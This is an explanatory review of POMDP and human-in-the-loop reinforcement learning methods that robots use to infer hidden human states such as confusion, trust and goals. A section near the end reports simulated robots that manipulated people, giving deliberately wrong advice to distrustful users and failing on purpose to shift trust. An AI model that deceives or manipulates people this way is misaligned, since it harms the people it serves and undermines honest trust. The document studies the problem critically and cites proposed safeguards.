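# Partial observability in human-robot interaction and human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

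## Why a robot cannot fully observe what a person thinks

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work alongside people, assist them or teach them. These robots must act partly on things they cannot observe directly, such as what a person wants, what the person has understood and whether the person trusts the robot. Engineers call this partial observability. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) explains that no sensor measures human intentions or mental state, so the robot must infer them from other data.

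Much of the research on acting well under this condition uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the learner) tries actions, receives a numerical score called reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Its early successes came in settings such as board games, where the learner sees the whole position and can practise millions of times. A learner that works with a person can't see what the person is thinking or practise with them that many times.

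### A tutor, a child and a hint

A robot tutoring a child in long division can give a hint or wait while the child works. A hint helps if the child is confused, but if the child is still thinking, it takes away the chance to find the step alone.

If the robot could observe the child's confusion directly, the task would be a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the agent fully observes the current state. An MDP has a set of states (confused, not confused) and a set of actions (hint, wait). Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and its reward function gives the score for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each tutoring session is an episode, or one complete run of the task. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot has observed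 to an action, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In this MDP, the best policy is simply to give a hint when the child is confused.

The real robot observes only pauses and answers. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the MDP with a set of observations, the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and a starting belief. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the actions and observations so far. With two states, a single number describes the belief, the probability that the child is confused, and the policy now maps that number to an action.

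Let the belief start at 0.5. The child then pauses for a long time. Confused children do this with probability 0.8, and children who are following do it with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Whether a belief of 0.73 justifies a hint depends on the rewards. If a hint scores +4 with a confused child and −6 with a child who is thinking, and waiting scores 0, a robot that counts only the immediate reward should give a hint when its belief that the child is confused exceeds 0.6. The pause has therefore changed the robot's decision from waiting to giving a hint.

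The full update also allows for the state having changed. For an action a, an observation o and a new state s′, the new belief is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a hint clears up confusion half the time and never causes it, giving the hint lowers the belief from 0.73 to 0.36 before the child has done anything. A second long pause lifts it back to 0.60, almost exactly the break-even point.

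A robot with this kind of model can also benefit from asking questions. Asking the child "Which step are you on?" doesn't advance the long division, but the answer updates the robot's belief about the child's progress. *How to be Helpful?* (2017), which treats a user's preferences as the hidden state, points out that such actions have value in a POMDP. In the corresponding MDP, they would waste time because the robot would already know the state.

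*Personalized Robot Tutoring using the Assistive Tutor POMDP (AT-POMDP)* (Ramachandran, Sebo and Scassellati, 2019) describes a fuller version of this tutor, built for fourth-grade pupils practising long division. Its 32 states combined four levels of knowledge, two of engagement and four codes for the attempt the child was on. The robot chose among an interactive tutorial, a worked example, a hint, a prompt to think aloud, a break for tic-tac-toe and no help. It observed only whether each answer was right and whether it came slowly, fast or in between. Fourteen children worked with this robot and fourteen with one that gave more help after successive mistakes. The first group achieved on average 0.41 of the improvement open to them between pretest and posttest, and the second 0.08. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because both groups finished with nearly the same score (0.53 and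 0.54) and much of the gap in gains reflects the first group's lower pretest average (0.30 against 0.44).

### Why better sensors do not settle it

A better camera would not reveal the hidden state. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot take turns at a construction task, each with a private view of the target. Both can see the workspace, the moves and the messages, but the robot cannot see the person's target or the rule by which the person picks a move. To update its belief, the robot needs a model of how someone with a given target behaves. The tutor also needs a model of the child, and its model consists of just two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3, which a camera cannot supply.

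One obstacle is that different mental states produce the same behaviour. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* lists a lowered brow among the signs of anger, confusion, concentration, doubt, pain and physical effort. A robot tutor that measured a child's brow precisely still could not tell from that alone whether the child was confused and needed a hint or was concentrating and should be left alone. *The Confrustion Constellation* (Baker, Cloude and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers learning to label pupils' emotions have also often struggled to tell confusion from frustration.

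Sometimes a person's face shows nothing useful about what they are thinking. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each held six scripted conversations with a social robot that interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, or told them too much or too little. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The best computer-vision model, working from video of the person, scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same design scored 0.78 when trained on short clips of obviously confused faces, so it could detect confusion when a face showed it. Seventeen human raters then watched 20 of the real exchanges without sound. They were right 56% of the time, below the 70% they would have scored by always answering "no mistake", and they agreed with one another no more than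 chance would predict.

The experiment has limits. The raters had no sound, participants may have pressed the button instead of frowning, and earlier studies of robots guiding physical tasks got better results from body movement. Speech and context might supply some of the information missing from the video. But many of the participants noticed the mistake and made no expression that a camera could have recorded.

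People also differ in how much their behaviour reveals. In *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026), a robot moved on to the next page of a task when the person's gaze signalled readiness. The cue worked less than half the time for four of the 17 people in the evaluation. Some failures came from glasses and reflected sunlight, which better hardware could fix. The others occurred because three people rarely looked back at the robot's face, so the robot could have learned little from their gaze even with a higher-resolution camera.

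In the hint example, such differences can lead the robot to interrupt when it shouldn't. A careful child might take long pauses with probability 0.7 even when following perfectly well. The correct belief after a pause is then 0.53, and the hint is a mistake, but a robot that uses the average child's numbers computes 0.73 and interrupts. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) includes this kind of difference in its model of tutoring. A student masters a topic after a certain number of successful practices, but the tutor never observes that number, so even a complete record of the student's work leaves the tutor unsure whether the student has mastered the topic.

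A person's state of mind also changes over time, sometimes for reasons a robot cannot observe. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* that two students with identical course records can suddenly diverge because one has taken a part-time job or has trouble at home, neither of which the tutoring system observes. A long examination comes closest to measuring directly what a student knows, but it takes time away from teaching. How long a student stays confused also matters. In the studies that Baker and colleagues review, confusion that a student soon resolves tends to go with better learning, and prolonged confusion with worse. Even if a robot could detect confusion perfectly, it would still have to predict whether the child was about to work the problem out before deciding whether to give a hint.

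Lastly, the robot's own actions change the behaviour it relies on to infer what a person thinks. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) describes drivers who stop letting a robot car merge once they have learned that it is always cautious. A child could similarly learn that the robot gives hints after long pauses. As children who are following begin to pause more often, their probability of pausing rises from 0.3 towards 0.8, and the robot learns less and less from a pause.

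### What is hidden, and how fast it changes

Confusion is one example of a hidden mental state, which is any condition of a person that affects behaviour but that no sensor measures directly. The table lists six others, from the fastest to change to the slowest. These rates are approximate and vary with the task.

| Hidden quantity | In the tutoring example | Usual pace of change |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | How much of the child's attention the problem is taking | Seconds to minutes |
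| Belief about the task | Which step the child thinks comes next | Can flip in one exchange |
| Goal | To understand the method, or just to finish the sheet | Minutes, sometimes a whole session |
| Trust | Whether the child expects the robot's hints to help | Builds or falls over repeated exchanges |
| Willingness to adapt | Readiness to try the robot's method over a familiar one | Over several sessions |
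| Preference | A liking for worked examples over questions | Weeks or longer |

The word "belief" has two meanings in this field. A child's belief about long division is part of the hidden state, while the robot's belief is a probability distribution over that state, so a robot can hold a belief about a person's belief. People's beliefs also change at different rates. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) classes beliefs, goals and emotions as changing often, and preferences, personality and general knowledge as more stable. Mun and colleagues treat a driver's belief about the robot as changing slowly and the driver's momentary strategy, such as pressing forward or playing safe, as changing quickly. The two schemes seem compatible, because an opinion about the next step can change at once, whereas an opinion about what sort of robot this is takes many encounters to form.

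The faster a person's state changes, the less useful old evidence is. If the child's state stayed the same and the robot gave no hint, a second long pause would raise the belief from 0.73 to 0.88, and a few more would make it nearly certain. If the state changed quickly, what the robot saw five minutes earlier would be out of date. Slowly changing states keep old evidence useful, but they often affect behavior only through quickly changing ones. In the driving model, a driver's opinion of the robot affects steering only through the driver's current strategy, so a driver in a hurry can look like one who expects the robot to yield.

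Researchers usually divide these quantities into a few levels to keep the model manageable. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) represents a worker's emotions by two variables with nine combinations, and infers them from body position, joint angles and joint speeds. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), trust is either high or low, and depends on the previous level of trust, whether the person let the robot make the last delivery, how that delivery went and how the robot responded. When a person carries the parcel by hand, the robot has no chance to succeed or fail, so low trust can prevent the experience that might have changed it. A planner can use such a model to choose actions partly for their effect on trust.

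### Sixty-two billion histories

All these models need data from people, and that data is sparse, meaning there are far fewer interactions than there are situations and actions to learn about. If a robot has 4 possible actions and a person has 3 possible responses, one exchange can go 12 ways. Ten exchanges can go 12^10 ways, or about 62 billion, which is more than seven for every person alive.

Studies of human-robot interaction typically have dozens of participants. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covered 84 studies and found a median of 36 participants, and *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) found an average of 44.7. The participants are also much alike. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies from the field's main conference and found that 203 of the 272 reported study locations were in Western countries.

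The count of 62 billion exaggerates the problem. If the robot follows one fixed rule without randomness, only the person's responses vary, which leaves 3^10, or 59,049, histories. Many histories also call for the same next action, so the robot can act on its belief instead of the full history. Lauri and colleagues explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that is relevant to choosing what to do next. In the hint example, the robot can summarize any of the billions of histories as one number between 0 and 1. But this works only if the model's probabilities are right, and someone has to estimate them from the same few dozen people. Formal hardness results confirm that there is no computationally easy way to solve the general problem.

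One remedy is to train the robot on simulated people, who never tire and cost almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues built a simulated classroom because, they say, no individual supplies enough data to train a model. They wrote rules for the simulated students from teaching experience and added some randomness. The simulation is useful for comparing algorithms and for seeing how much harder tutoring becomes when the tutor can observe less about the student. In their tests, reinforcement learning did about as well as simple hand-written rules, and it had trouble helping harder classes.

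A simulation cannot reveal how real children behave. If a simulator makes confused children pause 80% of the time and the others 30%, a tutor tuned to those figures will do well in it. Running more sessions produces more histories but adds no knowledge of people beyond what was built into the simulator. It will not include a careful child who pauses 70% of the time unless the programmer thought of that child. A simulated person can also stay the same from one encounter to the next, while a real one adapts. Mun and colleagues found that planners with a fixed model of the human lose performance over repeated encounters.

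### Partner and teacher

So far, the robot has had to work out what the person thinks, but the person can also help it learn. *Reinforcement Learning with People*, a 2017 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, divided its subject the same way, into learning systems that assist people and those that people assist.

The partner is the person the robot interacts with or serves, whose mental state matters to the outcome. The teacher is the person who supplies actions to the learner. When a therapist picks a robot's next move in a session with a patient, the therapist is the teacher and the patient is the partner. One person can fill both roles, as in the robotic wheelchair experiments that Lauri and colleagues describe. The user supplied an action at every step, the chair carried it out, and the system revised its estimate of what the user wanted.

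Supplying actions is one form of human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward in which a person contributes information or actions during training. A person can give a learner four main things:

- A reward is a score for what the learner has just done.
- A comparison is a judgement that one piece of behaviour was better than another.
- A demonstration is a performance of the task for the learner to imitate, and Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, include under this heading physically guiding the robot through the movement.
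- An action is a choice of what the learner should do now, in the situation it is in.

These contributions differ in how much information they give the learner. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), a child helps a robot match five English words to their translations, with three options for each word, by marking its answers right or wrong. Marking an answer wrong still leaves two options, whereas pointing to the correct translation would identify it immediately. The child gives reward and so is not a teacher in the narrow sense, though the paper calls the child a tutor. The child is certainly the partner, because the exercise is meant to help the child remember the words.

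## Modelling the hidden mental state and planning under uncertainty

A designer can model a partner's hidden mental state explicitly as a named variable, such as trust. The designer decides what values trust can take, how the robot's successes and failures change it, and how it affects what the person does. The robot keeps a belief over those values and uses that belief to plan, as the tutor did with the child's confusion.

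The best argument for this approach is that it needs relatively little data. Ten exchanges between a robot and a person can go 62 billion ways. But if the past affects the person's next choice only through a trust level from 1 to 7, the robot only has to learn how trust moves between the seven levels and what people do at each. A few hundred people can supply enough data for that. The model of the person is also separate from the task, so an engineer who changes the rewards can compute a new policy without recruiting participants again. And because the model includes the robot's effect on the person, a planner can choose an action that earns slightly less reward now but makes the person more trusting later.

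### Hidden goals and adaptable partners

Early models of this kind often treated only the person's goal as hidden. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) studied shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps without being told the person's goal. The robot inferred a probability for each goal from the person's steering. Finding the best action exactly was intractable, so the robot scored each action under each possible goal as if that goal were known, averaged the scores using its current probabilities, and took the action with the best average score.

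This shortcut assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step, so it gives no value to actions that only gather information. A tutor using it would never ask "Which step are you on?" *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) argues that the shortcut suits shared autonomy because the person steers continuously, which supplies information anyway. In the 2015 user study, people using the shortcut finished faster and with less input than when they used a system that first predicted the goal and then blended its commands with theirs. Their ratings were mixed because some disliked giving up control.

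People also change their goals in response to a robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed a model of this, and *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) extends it to shared autonomy. The model treats a person's adaptability, meaning their inclination to switch to the robot's way of doing a task, as hidden, and assumes that the person remembers only the last few steps. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of two partners who are carrying a table and must agree whether to turn it clockwise or counter-clockwise. The robot guides an adaptable partner towards its own choice but follows a stubborn partner's choice. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), teams performed significantly better with this approach than when only the robot adapted, and people trusted the robot about as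 much.

### Clearing a table with hidden trust

Trust is harder to model than a fixed goal because it changes with everything the robot does. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a POMDP around it. A robot arm and a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. At each step the robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes and picks up the object. The team's rewards are:

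| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The visible part of the state is which objects are still on the table, and the hidden part is the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. With five objects and seven trust levels, there are at most 2^5 × 7 = 224 states.

To learn how trust works, the researchers collected usable data from 222 people online. Each person watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to intervene, saw what happened, and answered four questions about trust after every step. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

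The first thing to learn from these data was how trust changes. If θ is the current trust level and e is what just happened (say, the robot dropped the can), the next trust level is

θ′ = α_e θ + β_e + random noise,

with separate values of α and β for each kind of event. In the fitted model, trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dipped slightly after interventions. A failure cost more trust when trust was high to begin with.

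The second was how trust affects choices. The model first converts trust into b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with this object:

b = S(γθ + η), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function S turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ and η depend on the object. The probability that the person lets the robot continue is then

S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure).

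If a person's estimate b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that they let the robot take a bottle rises only from 62% to 71%, but the chance for the wine glass rises from 5% to 86%. So a robot can use the bottles, which people will often let it handle anyway, to build the trust it needs for the glass.

The planning program SARSOP computed the policy in advance. It finds an approximate solution by concentrating on the beliefs that a good policy would reach. During the task, the robot estimated trust only from events on the table, without access to the questionnaire answers. Under the resulting policy, the robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. The comparison robot, which used a model without trust, started with the most valuable object, the glass.

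In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-based robot earned significantly more reward. People intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, with a real arm and 20 people, interventions on the can fell to zero and those on the glass fell by 71%. These are large effects, but neither experiment included a robot with a fixed rule to start with the safest object. Such a rule would have produced much the same order without estimating trust. The robot also never failed in these experiments, so trusting it more was always right.

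Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person ought to intervene. Using the same model of people, the planner reversed the order and had the robot reach for the glass first, while trust was still low. It could reuse that model because the model was kept separate from the task. A fixed rule of starting with the bottles would have built up trust just before the robot reached for a glass it would probably drop.

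### Actions that gather information

The researchers next let the simulated robot fail on purpose, and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The best policy now started with the can, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person intervened, trust was already low and the robot could go on to the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. Nobody programmed the robot to use the can as a test of trust. A POMDP planner finds such actions because a more accurate belief leads to better decisions later.

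A robot car can learn more about another driver by starting to change lanes than by waiting. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) simulates a robot car trying to change lanes in front of a driver who may be aggressive or conservative. Both kinds of driver keep their speed while the car waits, but when it starts to move over, a conservative driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate.

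Full POMDP planning was too slow for this task, so the researchers added a reward for changing the robot's belief about the driver. Suppose the robot initially thinks the driver is equally likely to be conservative or aggressive. When the robot's car moves over, conservative drivers slow down 90% of the time and aggressive drivers 10%. After seeing whether the driver slows down, the robot will be 90% sure which type the driver is. Each of the two probabilities has changed by 0.4, so the action earns a bonus proportional to 0.8. Waiting earns no bonus because it leaves the belief unchanged.

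Moving over to test a driver can also cause a crash, so the researchers reduced the bonus for actions that a careful human expert had rarely taken in the same situation. They ran each driving scenario 200 times and counted a near miss whenever the cars would have collided within a second at their current speeds. When the cars had plenty of room, exploring got the car to its goal sooner, with near misses in fewer than 2% of runs. When the cars were close, unrestricted exploration caused many near misses, and at an intersection the rate was above the 35% reported for ordinary traffic at one urban site. The expert's guidance reduced the rate significantly. The simulated drivers were based on recordings of ten people told to drive aggressively or conservatively, so real drivers may not fit these two types as clearly.

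Robots that touch people can gather information more gently. Cardona and colleagues describe robots that slightly turn an object during a handover to prompt a clarifying response, or hold it more loosely while unsure what the person intends.

### Learning the states of a helpful person

In the models described so far, the designer names the hidden state in advance. Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, let an algorithm find the states and named them afterwards. They studied prosociality, a person's tendency to help others even when helping leaves that person worse off.

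In the online game, a person and a robot each collect tokens in a set of rooms. In every round one of them gets trapped, and the other must stop collecting to free the trapped player. The robot chooses whether to help a trapped person and, when trapped itself, whether to make its room flash for attention. It learns how prosocial the person is only in rounds when it is trapped, by seeing whether the person comes to help.

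The first study had 540 participants, who played five rounds each with a robot that either helped or didn't, and either signalled or didn't. Help from the robot multiplied the odds of the person helping by about 10, which would turn a 50% chance into 91%. Signalling had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

The researchers then fitted the hidden states with expectation maximization. This algorithm starts with arbitrary probabilities, uses them to estimate which state each person was in during each round, uses those estimates to improve the probabilities, and repeats. They tried models with two to five states and chose four, which gave the best fit. After choosing the model, they labelled its states from non-prosocial to highly prosocial.

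The designers chose how much the robot should value a prosocial person, using token scores as a guide, rather than deriving it from the data. In the version they tested with people, the four states were worth about 0, 3, 14 and 41 points per round, and helping or signalling subtracted 15 points. In a two-round simulation, helping became the robot's main choice only when the designers made the high states worth even more.

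The second study compared the resulting policy with four simpler ones, with 100 new participants playing nine rounds each. Teams with the POMDP robot collected about 13 more tokens per round than teams whose robot never helped or signalled. They also collected 5 more than teams whose robot copied the person's last choice, and 6 more than teams whose robot looked only one step ahead. But teams whose robot always helped and signalled did just as well, with a difference of only 0.03 tokens. People helped the POMDP robot somewhat more often than that robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main advantage of planning was therefore that the robot needed to help and signal less often, which the token count doesn't reflect.

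### A fast strategy and a slow belief

BAIT, the driving model of Mun and colleagues, represents a driver's slow-changing belief about the robot car and fast-changing strategy as numbers. The belief runs from 0 (the robot will push ahead) to 1 (it will give way). The strategy is the weight the driver gives to making progress compared with avoiding a collision. A driver who expects the robot to give way shifts towards pressing forward.

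The robot tracks both the slow belief and the fast strategy with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses about the belief and, for each of those, 50 about the strategy. A guess gains weight if it predicted the driver's recent actions well. The robot also uses the gap between the cars and how quickly it is closing as evidence of what the driver now expects.

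To choose its next move, the robot simulates 100 possible action sequences, rules out the risky ones, and scores the rest on two costs. The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure whether the robot will yield. It is 0.05 for an undecided driver, 0.23 for one who is 90% sure the robot will push ahead, and 0.39 for one who is 90% sure it will yield. The trust cost favours predictable, accommodating behaviour. An adaptive version switches to influence when fewer than 60% of the robot's recent merges have succeeded or when the driver has come to expect it to yield, and otherwise goes back to building trust.

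Thirty people drove against the trust, influence and adaptive versions of the robot in a simulator, for 20 merges each. The adaptive version held drivers back about as well as the influence version. Both did better than the trust version, which let drivers win and which they learned to exploit. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the trust version, 3 for the adaptive version and 2 for the influence version. Median comfort was 5, 4 and 2, in the same order.

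In a separate simulation, a robot that was assertive but predictable did no better than the trust version. The researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain. The result mostly reflects that assumption, so it is weak evidence that unpredictability matters more than assertiveness. They did not test this kind of robot with real people.

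### The designer's guess

The main objection to all these models is that the designer guesses the states and the rules connecting them. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, the designers chose nine emotional states for the worker (three levels of motivation by three of aggression) and tested the robot only in simulation, which cannot show whether real workers fit those states.

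A wrong guess about a person's mental state can have serious consequences. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear while searching 15 sites for threats. It compares two assumptions about people who distrust the robot: that they ignore its advice and use their own judgement ("disuse"), or that they do the opposite of what it recommends ("reverse psychology").

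When trust started low and the robot's threat detection was accurate, the team scored −711 on average if the robot correctly assumed disuse and −809 if it wrongly assumed reverse psychology. Scores closer to zero mean less injury and lost time. With people who did use reverse psychology, the wrong assumption lowered the score from −768 to −878. When trust started high, the wrong assumption lowered the score by at most 16 points, because both kinds of people mostly followed the advice. The assumption therefore matters most with people who distrust the robot, but a robot that has worked only with trusting people will have little evidence about which assumption is right.

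Defenders of explicit models reply that researchers can learn the rules from data and compare rival models by how well they predict behaviour. Chen, Hsu and Lee did this for drivers and found that predictions were poor when the model ignored the robot's recent actions, better when it included the last two steps, and only slightly better still with a longer history. This supports the assumption that drivers respond to the robot and have short memories in such tasks.

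The evidence for trust is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared their model of people's choices with one that left trust out. The log-likelihood was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. The trust model fits better, but it uses two parameters per type of object instead of one. On the log-likelihood scale, the Akaike information criterion subtracts one point for each extra parameter, which would cancel nearly all of the 3.03-point gain. The table-clearing experiments are better evidence that the model is useful, although a simpler explanation could also account for their results.

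Another test is to remove the robot's estimate of the hidden state and check whether it performs worse. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* reports a small pilot of this test. A robot controlled by a language model, with a separate module tracking its belief about the person's target, finished in 5.2 steps on average. Without the module it took 6.4 steps, and a reinforcement-learning policy trained in advance took 10.2. The module updated the belief only about twice per task, so the pilot provides little evidence about tracking a state over time.

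Estimates of a person's mental state are hard to check. *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Mental State Estimation* (Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2025) compared its estimates with people's own reports. Ten people solved chess puzzles with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The study tracked how difficult each person found the puzzles, how frustrated and bored they were, and how much they wanted to skip a puzzle or quit. It fitted a model to each person using data from two sessions and tested the model on a third. In the third session, people reported their state only about once every three and a half minutes, and the model's errors grew between reports.

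The researchers corrected the model with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever has been more reliable. Using each report only once made almost no difference. Reusing the latest report at every step until the next one arrived reduced the average error from 12% to 9%. For one of the ten participants, the error fell by 13 percentage points, and for another it did not improve. The researchers note that most participants' states were fairly stable, so assuming that each person still felt as they had last reported might also have worked well, but they did not test this. They ran the filters on recorded data, so the study does not show whether a three-point improvement would make the robot behave better.

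Mun and colleagues had no self-reports of the states in their driving model, so they compared their estimates for real drivers with "true" states calculated from the recorded driving. This calculation used many of the same assumptions as the filter. The estimates matched the calculated states at least as well as they matched the known states of simulated drivers, but this is weak evidence because a wrong assumption could affect the estimates and the calculated states in the same way. Their predictions of where each car would go are a fairer test, and were about as accurate for real drivers as for simulated ones.

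### When influence becomes manipulation

A planner that models how its actions affect a person's mind can also plan to change that mind for the worse. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, the robot that assumed reverse psychology did this without any instruction to deceive. Under this assumption, a distrustful person reliably does the opposite of what the robot recommends, so the robot can get the intended result by recommending the wrong thing, and strong distrust is as useful as strong trust. The model also assumed that a failure changes trust twice as much as a success, so when trust was moderate, bad advice was the quickest way to make the person predictable. The robot did not manipulate the person under the disuse assumption.

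An extra reward for advice that turned out to be right, largest at the first sites and smaller later, stopped most of the manipulation. It did not stop it at the last site, where the robot no longer needed trust for later sites. With reverse-psychology people whose trust started low, the extra reward raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the team's score from −768 to −833.

The table-clearing robot that dropped bottles on purpose raises a similar concern, because it made the person more cautious about the glass by giving them a false belief that it couldn't handle bottles. Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust, since the person was right to doubt the robot's ability to handle the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, the policy scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for one that tried to maximize trust. But the model represents trust as a single number for the whole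 robot, so it can't represent the person's beliefs about the bottles and the glass separately.

In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), a robot worked with people on a shopping task without knowing the shopping list or being able to pick up small sweets. The robot's model included what the person believed about its abilities, and it earned extra reward for making that belief more accurate. It could hover over the sweets to show that it couldn't lift them. Of the 28 participants, 24 gave usable data. Those who worked with this robot earned more reward in the last three of five rounds, and reported more trust at the end, than those whose robot only tried to infer the shopping list. The comparison robot also lacked a model of the person's abilities, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the robot being open about its limits.

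Zahedi and colleagues recommend that robots designed to influence people tell them so, let them opt out, and use no more influence than necessary. They also recommend that the robots' operators keep audit logs. They leave the question of how people feel about such influence to future work.

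## Learning from interaction history without naming mental states

A robot can learn to summarize its history with a person, so the designer doesn't have to name mental states such as trust or adaptability in advance. The summary is a list of numbers, often called a latent vector, and none of them has to match a state that a psychologist would recognize.

The argument for this approach starts with why a robot estimates mental states at all. It does so to predict what the person will do and what reward will follow. If two histories lead to the same predictions, the robot should act the same way after both, even if the person was bored in one and distrustful in the other. Let h be the history, a the robot's next action, and o and r the observation and reward that follow. A summary z(h) keeps everything the robot needs if

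P(o, r | h, a) = P(o, r | z(h), a)

for every action, and if the robot can update z from its old value and whatever happens next.

A POMDP belief can fail this test if the designer's model is wrong, however much data the robot collects. The tutor's two states, for example, did not include one for the careful child. A learned summary could capture that this child's long pauses usually end in right answers, even if no designer had thought of careful children.

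### Predicting the next encounter

One way to learn a summary is with a recurrent neural network, which updates a vector after every observation and passes it to the policy. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, updated theirs once per encounter. Their method, called LILI, assumes that a partner keeps one strategy during an encounter and may change it before the next. It trains three neural networks:

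- The encoder turns the robot's states, actions and rewards from the last encounter into a vector z of eight numbers.
- The decoder takes z and the robot's current state and action, and predicts the robot's next state and reward.
- The policy chooses an action from the robot's current state and z.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximize the sum, over every step of the new encounter, of

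log p(next state, reward | state, action, z).

The robot never observes the partner's strategy. But the strategy affects the robot's results, so the decoder can predict those results well only if z contains information about what the partner will do. Training the policy on reward from many encounters lets it learn behaviour that changes the partner's next strategy.

In one simulation, the robot chased an unseen target that moved around a circle. The target moved clockwise if the robot had finished the last round inside the circle, and counterclockwise if outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current round went straight to the target. Without being told to influence the target, the full version alternately stopped short and overshot, which kept the target near the robot's starting point and earned more reward.

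The researchers then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the blocker's last block. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 44%, and LILI stopped 91%. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, LILI drew 41% of the shots to the left, compared with about a third for the version that considered only the current round.

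There was much less evidence from tests with people. One expert player, who followed the same rule as the robot striker, took 40 shots against each of two blockers. The blocker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 18, and the one trained with a version of LILI that ignored future rounds stopped 29. The full version was too brittle to use with people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which often failed when a human shot was slightly off.

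### Partners who change their rules

LILI assumes that every partner changes strategy according to the same fixed rule, but real people don't. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), ten people drove in a simulator beside a robot car that tried to slow them down. Each person met the car 12 times in each of three road settings. By the last encounter, the drivers were getting significantly further because they had learned to anticipate the car and avoid it.

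*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) added a second vector to represent the partner's rule. Suppose a robot and a person each choose coloured blocks. A person who copies the robot's last choice and one who avoids it may both pick red now but pick different blocks next time. The new method, RILI, uses the partner's last four strategies to infer how the partner is changing, and predicts the next strategy from this. Its policy also receives a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.

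In a simulated circle game with about 300 rules over 30,000 rounds, RILI learned to do about as well as a robot given the target's location. LILI did no better than a robot that always went to the centre.

Parekh and Losey also tested both methods with people. In a game of tag, 22 people hid on a circle while each robot started untrained and kept learning from one person to the next over 15,000 rounds. RILI caught them 37% more often than LILI. In the second study, 11 people chose blocks and a robot arm tried to match them, for 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 people. LILI reached for the middle block, the safest guess for a robot that cannot predict the person's choice, 87% of the time.

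In the block study, the researchers asked participants to keep to one pattern and not to choose at random, which made them easier to predict than they would normally be. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), who describe an earlier version of the method in *RILI*, went further and assigned each participant one of three patterns.

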